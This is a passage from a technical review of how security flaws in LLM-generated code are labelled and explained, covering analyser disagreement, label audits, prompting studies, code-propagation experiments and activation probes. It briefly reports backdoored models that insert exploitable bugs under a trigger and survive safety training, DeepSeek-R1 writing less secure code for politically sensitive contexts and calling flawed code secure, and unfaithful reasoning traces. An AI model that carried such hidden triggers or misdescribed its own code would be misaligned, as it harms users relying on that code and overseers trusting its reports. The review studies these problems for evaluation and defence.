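The query uses a placeholder, so there is no SQL injection. But the username comes from the form, so Mallory can type "alice" and delete Alice's orders. The safe version takes the name from `session['username']`. To distinguish the two versions, an analyser would need the rule that users may cancel only their own orders, which the code doesn't contain. Most errors in business logic also depend on information outside the code, as do settings that are dangerous only on a particular server.

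Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, ran into this limit with 567 Python snippets from seven AI tools. They wanted to label 12 types of weakness, but CodeQL found no instance of six of them, including missing authentication (CWE-306) and, more surprisingly, SQL injection (CWE-89), for which it has a dedicated query. They had GPT-4o label these six types, and it reported 51 cases of SQL injection. Their description suggests that some of the 51 used placeholders and lacked only additional input checks. Those would not count as CWE-89 under MITRE's definition, so the true number is probably between 0 and 51.

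Code that fails to compile or parse can be mislabelled as secure. For compiled languages such as C, CodeQL builds its database by monitoring the compiler, so a file that fails to compile never enters the database. Python needs no build, but an analyser still has to parse the file. In both cases, failure produces an empty report, which a script will record as "secure" unless it checks for the failure. Broken code can therefore lower a model's measured rate of insecure code, so evaluators should label it separately.

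### How far analysers disagree

Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, had ten models write C and C++ programs for 84 prompts, once with a neutral instruction and once with one that stressed security. They ran CodeQL, Snyk Code and Meta's CodeShield on the roughly 1,600 programs. CodeQL reported 38 types of weakness, Snyk Code 13 and CodeShield 3, and no CWE number was reported by all three.

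The tools' results differ just as much on individual models. Of the 82 programs that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote under the neutral instruction, CodeQL flagged 28, CodeShield flagged 3 and Snyk Code flagged none. The results also conflict on whether the security instruction helped. With that instruction, the number of weakness types CodeQL found fell from 37 to 29, but the number Snyk Code found rose from 10 to 12.

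Part of this disagreement arises because the tools give the same flaw different CWE numbers. A program that writes past the end of a buffer can appear as CWE-119, the general class, in CodeShield's results, as CWE-122 in Snyk Code's and as CWE-120 or CWE-787 in CodeQL's. CodeQL's total is also inflated. Four CWE numbers for unsafe file paths have identical counts for every model, which suggests that each result from a single query is counted under all four. A more informative comparison would map the CWE numbers to a common level of the hierarchy and then compare which programs each tool flags.

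Shahid and colleagues may also understate the share of vulnerable files, because they calculate it from all generated files, although CodeQL could analyse only those that compiled. Under the security instruction, CodeQL flagged an unusually low 5% of Llama2-7B's files, but Llama2-7B was also one of the three models with the most files that failed to compile.

Disagreement shows that some labels are wrong but not which ones. Dai and colleagues therefore inspected a small sample by hand, taken from programs by a version of Mistral-7B that had been fine-tuned for security. They also tested two language models as judges. (They mention 44 programs, but their counts add up to 42.)

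| Labeller | Insecure programs flagged, out of 21 | Secure programs flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B as judge | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 insecure programs. Llama labelled every program insecure, so its recall was perfect but its labels don't distinguish insecure programs from secure ones. These figures are rough because the sample has only 21 insecure programs. CodeQL's measured recall is 10%, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Still, the sample makes it hard to believe the nearly perfect scores that CodeQL gave all the models in this study.

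### Flags compared with exploits, security tests and a judge

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, checked analyser flags on a larger scale. They mainly wanted to know whether a model writes safer code if it receives the analyser's alerts while it is writing. To avoid grading the analysers with their own results, they took their security labels from elsewhere. Three models wrote Python programs for three benchmarks, each with a different source of labels:

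- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with unit tests for function and separate unit tests for security.
- From BaxBench they used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file, along with the benchmark's exploits.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks. Its makers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a test model's solution, so alerts are common by design. A language model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each program was secure.

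They then ran Semgrep and Bandit on the programs that worked and counted a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert. The table gives the results for two of the models. The last column is the false-positive rate, the share of secure programs that the analysers flag. It can be calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
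|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 30.8% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86.1% |
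| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 71.1% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers' precision is 75% to 80%, about what flagging programs at random would achieve, because most of the programs are insecure. The analysers miss about 95% of the programs that fail a security test. Many of the weaknesses in these programs have no pattern that a rule could match.

In BaxBench, an alert can be correct in general but wrong for the task. The benchmark's specification requires each application to accept connections from any network address, because the tests and exploits come from outside the application's container. Semgrep has a rule against this setting, and its alert was the most frequent. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the analysers flagged secure applications slightly more often than exploitable ones.

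On RiskyPy, the analysers have high recall because they flag nearly every program. If the judge's labels are correct, the analysers also rank the models in the wrong order. They flag a larger share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs than of the other model's, even though the judge labels a smaller share of them insecure.

Lunghi and colleagues used one general set of 225 Semgrep rules without adjusting it, so their results don't cover all static analysis. They couldn't include CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line. A rule set chosen for the weaknesses under test would probably do better. The programs also come from repeated runs on the same tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of programs from different tasks would.

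Experiments with alerts during generation suggest that an analyser used to improve code should not also measure the improvement. In one method, the software deletes the flagged line, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. Lunghi and colleagues call this "Steering", although it changes only the prompt and does not edit the activations directly. On RiskyPy, this method raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that worked and triggered no alerts from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the share that worked and that the judge considered secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Across four such methods and three models, the improvement was significant in all 12 comparisons when measured by the analysers, but in only two when measured by the judge.

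Deleting flawed code instead of fixing it can also stop an analyser from reporting a flaw. Dai and colleagues looked at 63 tasks on which a method called PromSec had turned working but insecure code into code that was rated secure but no longer worked. In 58 of them, PromSec had removed the code with the flaw.

### Correcting a rate for wrong labels

If the recall and false-positive rate of an analyser are known, the true rate can in principle be calculated from the flagged rate. Flagged programs are either insecure ones that the analyser caught or secure ones that it flagged by mistake, so

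$$\text{flagged} = \text{recall} \times \text{true} + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{true})$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{recall} - \text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Take an invented example with figures in the range that Lunghi and colleagues found on RiskyPy. Of 1,000 working programs, 500 are insecure. The analyser flags 800, with a precision of 52%, so 416 of the flagged programs are insecure and 384 are secure. Recall is 416 / 500 = 83.2%, and the false-positive rate is 384 / 500 = 76.8%. The correction then recovers the right answer:

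$$\frac{0.800 - 0.768}{0.832 - 0.768} = \frac{0.032}{0.064} = 50\%$$

But the denominator is so small that each extra percentage point of flagged programs raises the estimate by about 16 points. If the analyser flags 810 programs instead of 800, the estimate rises to 65.6%. If it flags 760, the estimate is −12.5%, which is impossible. With 1,000 independent programs, sampling error alone gives the flagged rate a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points, which the correction widens to about ±39 points. Uncertainty about recall and the false-positive rate widens it further.

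The same formula works well with a better analyser. At a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, one extra point of flagged programs moves the estimate by only 1.3 points. This sensitivity depends on the gap between recall and the false-positive rate, which is never larger than 11 points in the table above. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, the gap is negative, so a higher flagged rate would lower the estimate.

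An analyser's error rates measured on one model's code cannot safely be applied to another's. On RiskyPy, combining the recall and false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B with the flagged rate for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash gives an impossible insecure-code rate of 187%. The two models make different mistakes and trigger different rules, so the analyser's labels need to be checked separately for each. The analyser's errors would also distort a probe trained on its labels, since the probe could learn to predict the alert instead of the weakness.

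### Exploits, security tests, model judges and reviewers

Tests that run exploits rarely raise false alarms, but they miss attacks that nobody scripted and only work on running applications. When Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, the share of applications that were successfully exploited dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also dropped, from 65.9% to 48.0%. Many of the applications had stopped accepting outside connections, so neither users nor exploits could reach them.

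Security unit tests call a function with hostile input and check what it does. They take less work to write than exploits and can test a single function, such as one that should reject a path outside a permitted folder. They miss any hostile input that their author didn't think of. They can also fail a secure program, for instance when it rejects the input with a different error from the one the test checks for.

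Model judges can look for weaknesses that have no fixed pattern, such as the missing check in `cancel_orders`, and they don't need the code to run. But they can raise many false alarms, as the sample by Dai and colleagues showed. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, reported that one program leaked sensitive information through its logs, although the program didn't write any logs. Morkonda and colleagues told GPT-4o to report only weaknesses it was highly confident about, then checked the reported ones by hand. These steps can remove false alarms, but they don't reveal what the model missed.

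Other labelling methods are usually checked against human review, but reviewers also disagree. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 RiskyPy programs. They agreed on 33 (66%). One considered 30 programs secure and the other only 17, so they mostly differed in how strict they were. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.36, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 agreed with each engineer on more than 70% of the programs, more often than they agreed with each other. On the 33 programs where the engineers agreed, its label matched theirs 85% of the time.

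This makes the judge about as reliable as one engineer, which isn't very reliable. Its mistakes affect the precision and recall figures for RiskyPy. If those mistakes are independent of the analysers' mistakes, they make the alerts look less informative than they are. The results for BaxBench and SecEvalPlus don't depend on the judge.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as insecure. Morkonda and colleagues found 381 cases of exposed information (CWE-200), 69% of which were Flask web applications with debug mode on. Debug mode is dangerous on a public server but normal on a programmer's own machine. A study that counts it as insecure will report a much higher rate than one that doesn't, even if both apply their own rules correctly.

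### Auditing a sample of labels

A researcher with thousands of analyser labels can check a few hundred by hand and use the results to correct the overall rate. The sample has to include unflagged programs, because checking only flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not missed weaknesses. The procedure below continues the example of 1,000 working programs, of which the analyser flagged 800.

1. Write down what counts as insecure before looking at any code. The definition should say which weaknesses are in scope, which inputs an attacker controls and how to treat cases such as debug mode.
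2. Set aside files that don't parse or compile, and report their number separately.
3. Draw one random sample from the flagged programs and another from the unflagged ones, for example 100 of each. Spread both over as many tasks as possible, since several programs for one task tend to share the same flaw.
4. Give the programs to two reviewers in random order, together with the task descriptions. Hide the analyser's output and the name of the model, so that neither can influence the label.
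5. Have the reviewers work separately, and report how often they agree. Where they disagree, a third reviewer can decide, or someone can try to write an exploit.
6. Weight each sample by the size of its group. Suppose the reviewers find 52 insecure programs among the 100 flagged ones and 42 among the 100 unflagged ones. The estimated rate is then 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 42% = 50%.
7. Calculate precision and recall from the same numbers. Precision is 52%. The estimated number of insecure programs is 416 among the flagged and 84 among the unflagged, so recall is 416 / 500 = 83.2%.

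If the 200 programs are independent, the 95% interval around the 50% estimate is about 8 points either way. The correction formula gave 39 points because it divides by the small difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which the weighted estimate doesn't do. Reviewing only the flagged programs would have found just the 416 and put the rate at 41.6%.

The best way to divide the reviewers' time between flagged and unflagged programs depends on how many there are of each. On a benchmark like SecEvalPlus, where the analysers flag about one program in 20, nearly all the insecure programs are unflagged, so most of the sample should come from the unflagged programs.

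The audit may also show that one rule causes most of the false alarms, as Semgrep's network rule did on BaxBench. It then makes sense to switch that rule off and label everything again, but the researcher needs to check the new labels on a fresh sample. The old sample would make the analyser look better than it is, because the researcher has already used it to choose the rules.

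## What an insecure-code rate leaves unexplained

An audit can confirm that 40% of a model's programs really are insecure, but it can't tell anyone why. Suppose two models each write insecure code on 40% of the same tasks. On the order route, both join strings, trigger the same alert and fall to the same attack. At least four explanations fit both models, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Explanation | Remedy |
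|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge. It could not write the placeholder version even if asked. | Train it on secure examples, or put such examples in the prompt |
| It has the knowledge, but the prompt does not call on it. | Change the prompt |
| It copies a pattern that is common in its training data or in the surrounding code. | Clean up the training data or the repository |
| Training has made it prefer insecure code, perhaps only in certain situations. | Find and undo the training responsible, or stop using the model |

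("Knowledge" here only means that the model can produce or pick out the secure version under some prompt.)

A wrong guess about why a model writes insecure code wastes effort or does harm. Fine-tuning a model on placeholders achieves little if it already uses them on request. A reminder to write secure code won't help with a library whose safe functions the model never learned. If training has made a model prefer insecure code, a reminder may hide that preference during testing but leave it in place elsewhere. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model, since its SQL errors and memory errors may have different causes.

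*SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, makes the same argument and adds further cases. A model may apply only part of a defence, put a check in the wrong place, or block an attack by breaking the program. A pass/fail verdict doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Testing knowledge separately from code

One way to test whether a model lacks security knowledge is to question it directly. Patir and colleagues turned 456 rules from two catalogues of secure-coding advice, OWASP and CERT, into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.5% on the OWASP questions. But on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks with functional and security tests, 40% of the working programs it wrote were insecure.

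Ignorance of the general rules can't explain most of that 40%. But a model can know the rule "use parameterised queries" without knowing how to write them with a particular library. Models with higher knowledge scores also tended to write better code. Across ten models, the rank correlation between the knowledge score and the share of CWEval programs that were both functional and secure was 0.71, though part of that may be because stronger models do better on both tests.

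Another approach is to have a model review its own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable and flagged 70 (79%). The paper treats this as evidence that the models have the security knowledge but fail to apply it when they write code. But model judges often flag secure code too, so the 79% is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate.

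In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 pairs of reference programs. It flagged 365 of the 400 insecure programs, but also 305 of the 400 secure ones. A model's written verdict can stay the same even after someone fixes the flaw.

### BRACE: naming the risk in the prompt

If a model has the security knowledge but the prompt doesn't lead it to use it, a better prompt should be enough to get secure code. Xu and colleagues tested this with BRACE, in which a separate model, Gemma-4-31B, reads the task and lists the weaknesses that could arise. Software checks the list against the CWE catalogue and adds the official descriptions and countermeasures to the prompt. For the order route, the prompt would probably mention CWE-89 and recommend parameterised queries. The model that writes the code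 gets no further training and no example programs.

The main benchmark, CyberNative, has 142 test tasks in each of C++, Java and Python. When the prompt contained only the task, six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote safe code 21.8% of the time. Adding a general request for secure code raised this to 84.3%, and naming the risks raised it to 95.4%. Four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters reached 33.9% with the general request and 91.2% when the prompt named the risks.

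Two further experiments with the open-weight models help explain the gain. When the prompt contained randomly chosen CWE entries in the same format, the safe-code rate was only 44.2%, so security vocabulary alone is not enough. When it contained only the numbers and names of the relevant CWEs, the rate was still 88.0%. That prompt included no advice on avoiding the weaknesses, so the models must already have been able to write the safe version in most of these cases.

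However, a model that is given the name of a weakness doesn't have to work out which weakness to look for. The open-weight models reached only 54.9% when they had to find and repair the flaws in their own drafts. Some of them may be able to write the fix but not recognise when it is needed, which is also a lack of knowledge.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the benchmark. Some CyberNative tasks include explicit instructions to write unsafe code. One is to copy a long sentence into an array of ten characters using `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check lengths. In the safe solution printed in the paper, the model also shortens the sentence, which wasn't part of the task. Because of tasks like this, the 21.8% partly measures whether the model follows instructions. The labels come from a small judge model that agreed with human reviewers on 84% of 142 generated programs.

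The improvement is smaller on benchmarks that run the code. On CWEval, Xu and colleagues drew ten programs per task from each of six open-weight models and counted the tasks for which at least one program was both functional and secure. The share was 49.7% with a plain prompt, 61.9% with a general request and 69.6% with named risks. On BaxBench, where they tested only Gemma-4-31B with one attempt per task, the figures were 33.8%, 37.3% and 42.2%.

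BRACE is good evidence that models write many insecure programs despite knowing the fix. It is weaker evidence about the other explanations, because naming the flaw in the prompt would help both a model that copies common patterns and a model that training had pushed towards writing insecure code by default.

### SPLASH: repeated samples and a reviewer's probabilities

Several outputs for the same prompt give more information than a single label of secure or insecure. If a model writes the secure and insecure versions about equally often, choosing among several samples may be enough to get a secure program, but if it nearly always writes the insecure version, something other than the choice of sample has to change.

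Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, used 899 tasks with both functional and security tests, 819 of them from SeCodePLT. The prompts mentioned no CWE and no particular security requirement. Twelve models each wrote six programs per task, three at a temperature of 0.2 and three at 0.8. The study also tested two frontier models and two agents on 80 of the tasks. Of the programs that could be tested, 38,774 worked, and 14,495 of those (37%) failed a security test.

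| Generator | Tasks | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models | 899 | 24–60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 899 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 8% |
| Two agents | 80 | 31% and 34% |

The agents ran on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their rates don't show that agents are less secure than plain models. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is also hard to reconcile with its rate on CyberNative, where the judge labeled 76% of its programs unsafe under a plain prompt. The two rates differ by a factor of nine, but they also come from different tasks, labels and denominators.

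Rahman and colleagues found that the task explains 57% of the variation in whether a working program is insecure, and the model only 6%. Some of the task's effect comes from the tests. For CWE-770, which covers programs that allocate resources without a limit, 98% of the tasks test a limit that the prompt never states, so failing such a test is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of security.

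Agreement within tasks was also strong. For 86% of the insecure programs, every other sample from the same model, task and temperature was insecure too. Drawing a few more samples therefore often won't produce a secure version. Each program had at most two other samples to compare with, so the model might still write a secure version if sampled many more times.

Could the model's own uncertainty reveal the flaw? Rahman and colleagues measured uncertainty as the average negative log-probability of the program's tokens:

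$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(c_t)$$

Here $p(c_t)$ is the probability the model gave token $c_t$ when writing it. The measure's AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure program scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, and guessing gives 0.5. Uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.61 overall and 0.47 on the CWEval tasks. The most uncertain statement was the flawed one in 5% of programs, compared with 9% for a statement chosen at random.

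To see why this signal is so weak, suppose that in the order route a model gives the quote mark a probability of 99.9% and the question mark 0.1%. The entropy of that choice, a measure of its unpredictability, is about 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even choice. Almost every sample then contains the same flaw, generated with the same probabilities, so the token probabilities can't separate good samples from bad ones. The model's activations can't either, because the same text produces the same activations.

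The method that gives *SPLASH* its name gets around this by using a second reading of the finished code. A model called the auditor, usually Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, receives the program without its comments. One prompt asks it to review the code for security and another asks it to review the code for style. In both cases it should return the program unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The auditor doesn't actually write a review. Software feeds it the existing program as if it were the answer and records the probability of each token. The "audit pressure" on a token is

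$$d_t = \log p_{\text{style}}(c_t) - \log p_{\text{security}}(c_t)$$

In one program, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B passed a user's formula to Python's `eval`, which can run arbitrary code. The auditor gave the token that followed `eval` a probability of 51% under the style prompt and less than 1% under the security prompt. The pressure on that token is therefore at least ln(0.51 / 0.01) ≈ 3.9. If a check is missing, the pressure appears on the first token after the point where the check should be, because the auditor would have started writing the check there.

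The pressure on a statement, $A$, is the sum of the positive values of its tokens, and a program's score is the highest pressure on any of its statements. Summing over the whole program would penalise long programs, which are often the secure ones because they contain more checks. If the security reviewer edits for all the reasons the style reviewer does, plus an independent one, the probability that a security fix begins in a given statement is $1 - e^{-A}$, which is 98% for a pressure of 3.9.

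Rahman and colleagues tested the score on 1,305 sets of samples that contained both secure and insecure working programs. The program with the lowest score was secure in 74.3% of the sets, compared with 64.7% for the program with the lowest uncertainty and 54.0% for a random pick. But asking the same auditor whether each program was vulnerable and using its probability of "yes" did about as well (74.2%).

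Unlike a yes/no answer, audit pressure can also locate the flaw. It ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of 4,091 insecure programs. A static analyser could also find the flaw in these programs, so missing checks are probably underrepresented. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a judge, located 70% of the flaws, compared with 54% for audit pressure.

Audit pressure depends on the auditor's token probabilities as well as the finished code, but not on the activations of the model that wrote the program. A high score shows what the auditor would change, and the auditor may be a different model from the writer. In a variant where open-weight models audited their own code, they picked a secure program 67.5% of the time, though several small models did worse than with uncertainty alone.

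Rahman and colleagues conclude that capable models have the security knowledge but that it stays inactive while they write. Self-auditing supports the claim that models have the knowledge. Whether it stays inactive depends on the model's state during writing, which they did not measure. Wendlinger and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that models often represent a flaw as they write it.

### Why a model's explanation may not give the cause

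If asked why it joined strings, the model might answer that it followed the style of the file. This explanation, like the code, is only a likely continuation of the text. Anyone who reads the file could give the same explanation, so its plausibility is no evidence that the style of the file determined the choice.

The reasoning that some models write before they answer has a similar problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that it can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it does reflect this. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests of faithfulness that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same after a step is changed, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

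Other experiments plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and others in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, though it notes that they are still more faithful than other models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a newer study of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These percentages may not apply to security choices in code, but they are low enough that a model's stated reason needs a separate check.

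*Position* (2026) describes a suitable test of a model's explanation for its own behaviour. Researchers change the factor given as decisive and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. For example, if the explanation is that the model joined strings to build a query because the rest of the file does so, a researcher can rewrite the other queries with placeholders and sample again.

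### Changing the surrounding code

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment with coding agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They took 20 real memory-safety flaws from five C and C++ projects, removed the code around each flaw and had agents write it again. They prepared secure and insecure versions of similar code elsewhere in each project and kept the task otherwise identical. They confirmed that the original flawed code still crashed in both versions and that the official fix still worked in both, so the change could affect the result only through what the agent wrote.

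All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure. The share of programs that compiled and withstood the known attack fell by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The effect on a typical task is probably smaller, because Sun and colleagues chose places with similar code to copy. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. The share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 points lower with insecure neighbours than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbours.

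When asked about their vulnerable code, the agents attributed it to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases, which fits these results. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures rose from 9 to 58 in 100, so about 49 of the 58 would probably not have happened next to secure code. This makes the agents' explanations believable on average, but it doesn't confirm any particular one. When separately asked to review the code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases.

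These experiments also help to choose a remedy. Telling agents to follow the existing style doubled the harm from insecure neighbours for one model, GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Warning agents not to copy bugs reduced the harm compared with the style instruction, but also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours. The warning seems to make agents rely less on existing code in general. Fixing the existing code avoids this trade-off.

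### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

An experiment can show that an input changes the insecure-code rate without showing why. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a case. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, 50 coding tasks and varied one sentence of its instructions. The sentence could say, for example, that the code was for a financial institution or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. The model answered each task five times with each of 121 versions of the sentence, for a total of 30,250 answers.

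When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the answers (68 of 250) were vulnerable, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such context. The context had nothing to do with the coding tasks. A language model labelled the answers, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad result, because it gives this rate for only one very specific scenario. The objection has some force, because with 250 answers per version, chance alone could put the highest of 120 rates up to about six points above the baseline. The Tibet figure is eight points above it, and CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. Such an effect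 is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

CrowdStrike acknowledges that it can't determine why DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when prompts included political context. The company considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. Another possibility is that the political terms appear near worse code in the training data. Either explanation would produce the same insecure-code rates. Not knowing how to write secure code is a poor explanation, because the tasks were the same with and without the political context.

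The model's own text doesn't settle the question either. It described one badly flawed payment program as a "secure foundation". It also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, and in some of those cases it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning just before refusing.

### When it is enough to know which input matters

Many decisions don't require knowing what happens inside the model. If naming the risks makes a team's generated code safer, the team can name them without knowing whether this activates dormant knowledge or overrides a bad habit. A company that uses coding agents has good reason to repair old vulnerabilities first, because agents copy them. CrowdStrike recommends that companies test a model in the environment where they will use it, which requires only its outputs. A controlled change to the input also shows that the changed text caused the difference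 in output, which asking the model cannot show.

An insecure-code rate can show the effect of an input only if somebody thinks to test it. CrowdStrike found the effect of political context because it had guessed which topics might be sensitive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hubinger and others trained a model to insert exploitable bugs under a trigger condition, and the behaviour survived later safety training. If the test prompts never include the trigger, such a model can have the same insecure-code rate as a harmless one.

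## Training a linear probe to read a security signal

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a signal in a model's activations that corresponds to a security flaw in the code it writes. Changing a prompt can show that an input affects the code, but not whether such a signal exists. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the code is insecure. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the model's.

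### Fitting the probe

The training data are contrastive pairs, such as the two versions of the order route. Writing good pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually take functions from real projects before and after somebody fixed a weakness. A common source is SVEN, a dataset He and Vechev published in 2023. Both versions come from the same project and do nearly the same job, so differences in topic and style mostly cancel out.

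The researcher then runs each function through the model and records the residual stream at every layer. For a function of 200 tokens, Llama3.1-8B produces 200 vectors per layer, but the probe needs one vector per function, so the researcher reduces them to one, a step called pooling. The usual options are to keep the last token's vector, average over all tokens, or take the highest value of each entry across tokens (max pooling). If a flaw raises one entry by 10 at a single token, the average over 200 tokens rises by only 0.05, while the maximum can rise by the full 10. The last token's vector reflects the flaw only if attention heads have carried the information there.

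The best layer and pooling method vary between studies. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) used the last token and got the best results from the last layer. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) got better results from averaging across tokens than from the last token, and the signal weakened in the final layers of most models. Researchers therefore try many combinations and keep the one that does best in cross-validation. This means training the probe on most of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating with a different part left out each time.

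The usual probe is a logistic regression. If $x$ is the pooled vector, the estimated probability that the function is insecure is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for insecure functions and 0 for secure ones. The sum penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights.

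The probe needs this penalty because it has so many weights. With 4,096 weights and an offset, it can perfectly fit any labelling of up to 4,097 functions, even a random one, except in unusual cases such as when two functions have identical vectors. Yu and colleagues had only about 50 to 150 training examples per weakness, so high accuracy on the training data is not evidence of a security signal.

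The test functions should come from projects not used in training, because code within a project shares names, helper functions and coding style. A harder test uses types of weakness absent from the training data. For example, a probe that has only learned the vocabulary of SQL queries should fail to detect a missing permission check.

### AUC and paired win-rate

Researchers report two different scores for probes. The AUC (the same measure as AUROC) compares every insecure function with every secure one. If $V$ is the set of insecure functions and $S$ the set of secure ones, it is

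$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|V|\,|S|}\sum_{v \in V}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}[p(v) > p(s)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and a tie counts as half. The paired win-rate compares each insecure function $v_i$ only with its own fixed version $s_i$:

$$\text{win-rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[p(v_i) > p(s_i)]$$

Guessing gives 50% on both, but they can otherwise be far apart. Take three invented pairs:

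| Function | Insecure version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Order route | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Login page | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| File upload | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The insecure version scores higher in every pair, so the win-rate is 100%. But it scores higher in only six of the nine possible comparisons between an insecure and a secure version, so the AUC is 0.67. No threshold separates the two groups, because scores differ much more between functions than between the insecure and secure versions of the same function.

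Using C code from real projects, Melo and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal representations of vulnerable and fixed functions. In 87–88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further in that direction. Yet their best ordinary linear probe had an AUC of only about 0.65, and a small neural network did no better. A vulnerability detector normally gets one function with nothing to compare it to, so the pairwise result doesn't make the method usable as a detector. Code review is an exception, because every proposed change comes with the old version.

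### Five reviewer models and 147 vulnerabilities

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) tested probes on both familiar and new types of weakness. Wiryadi used five open-weight models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, as reviewers of finished code.

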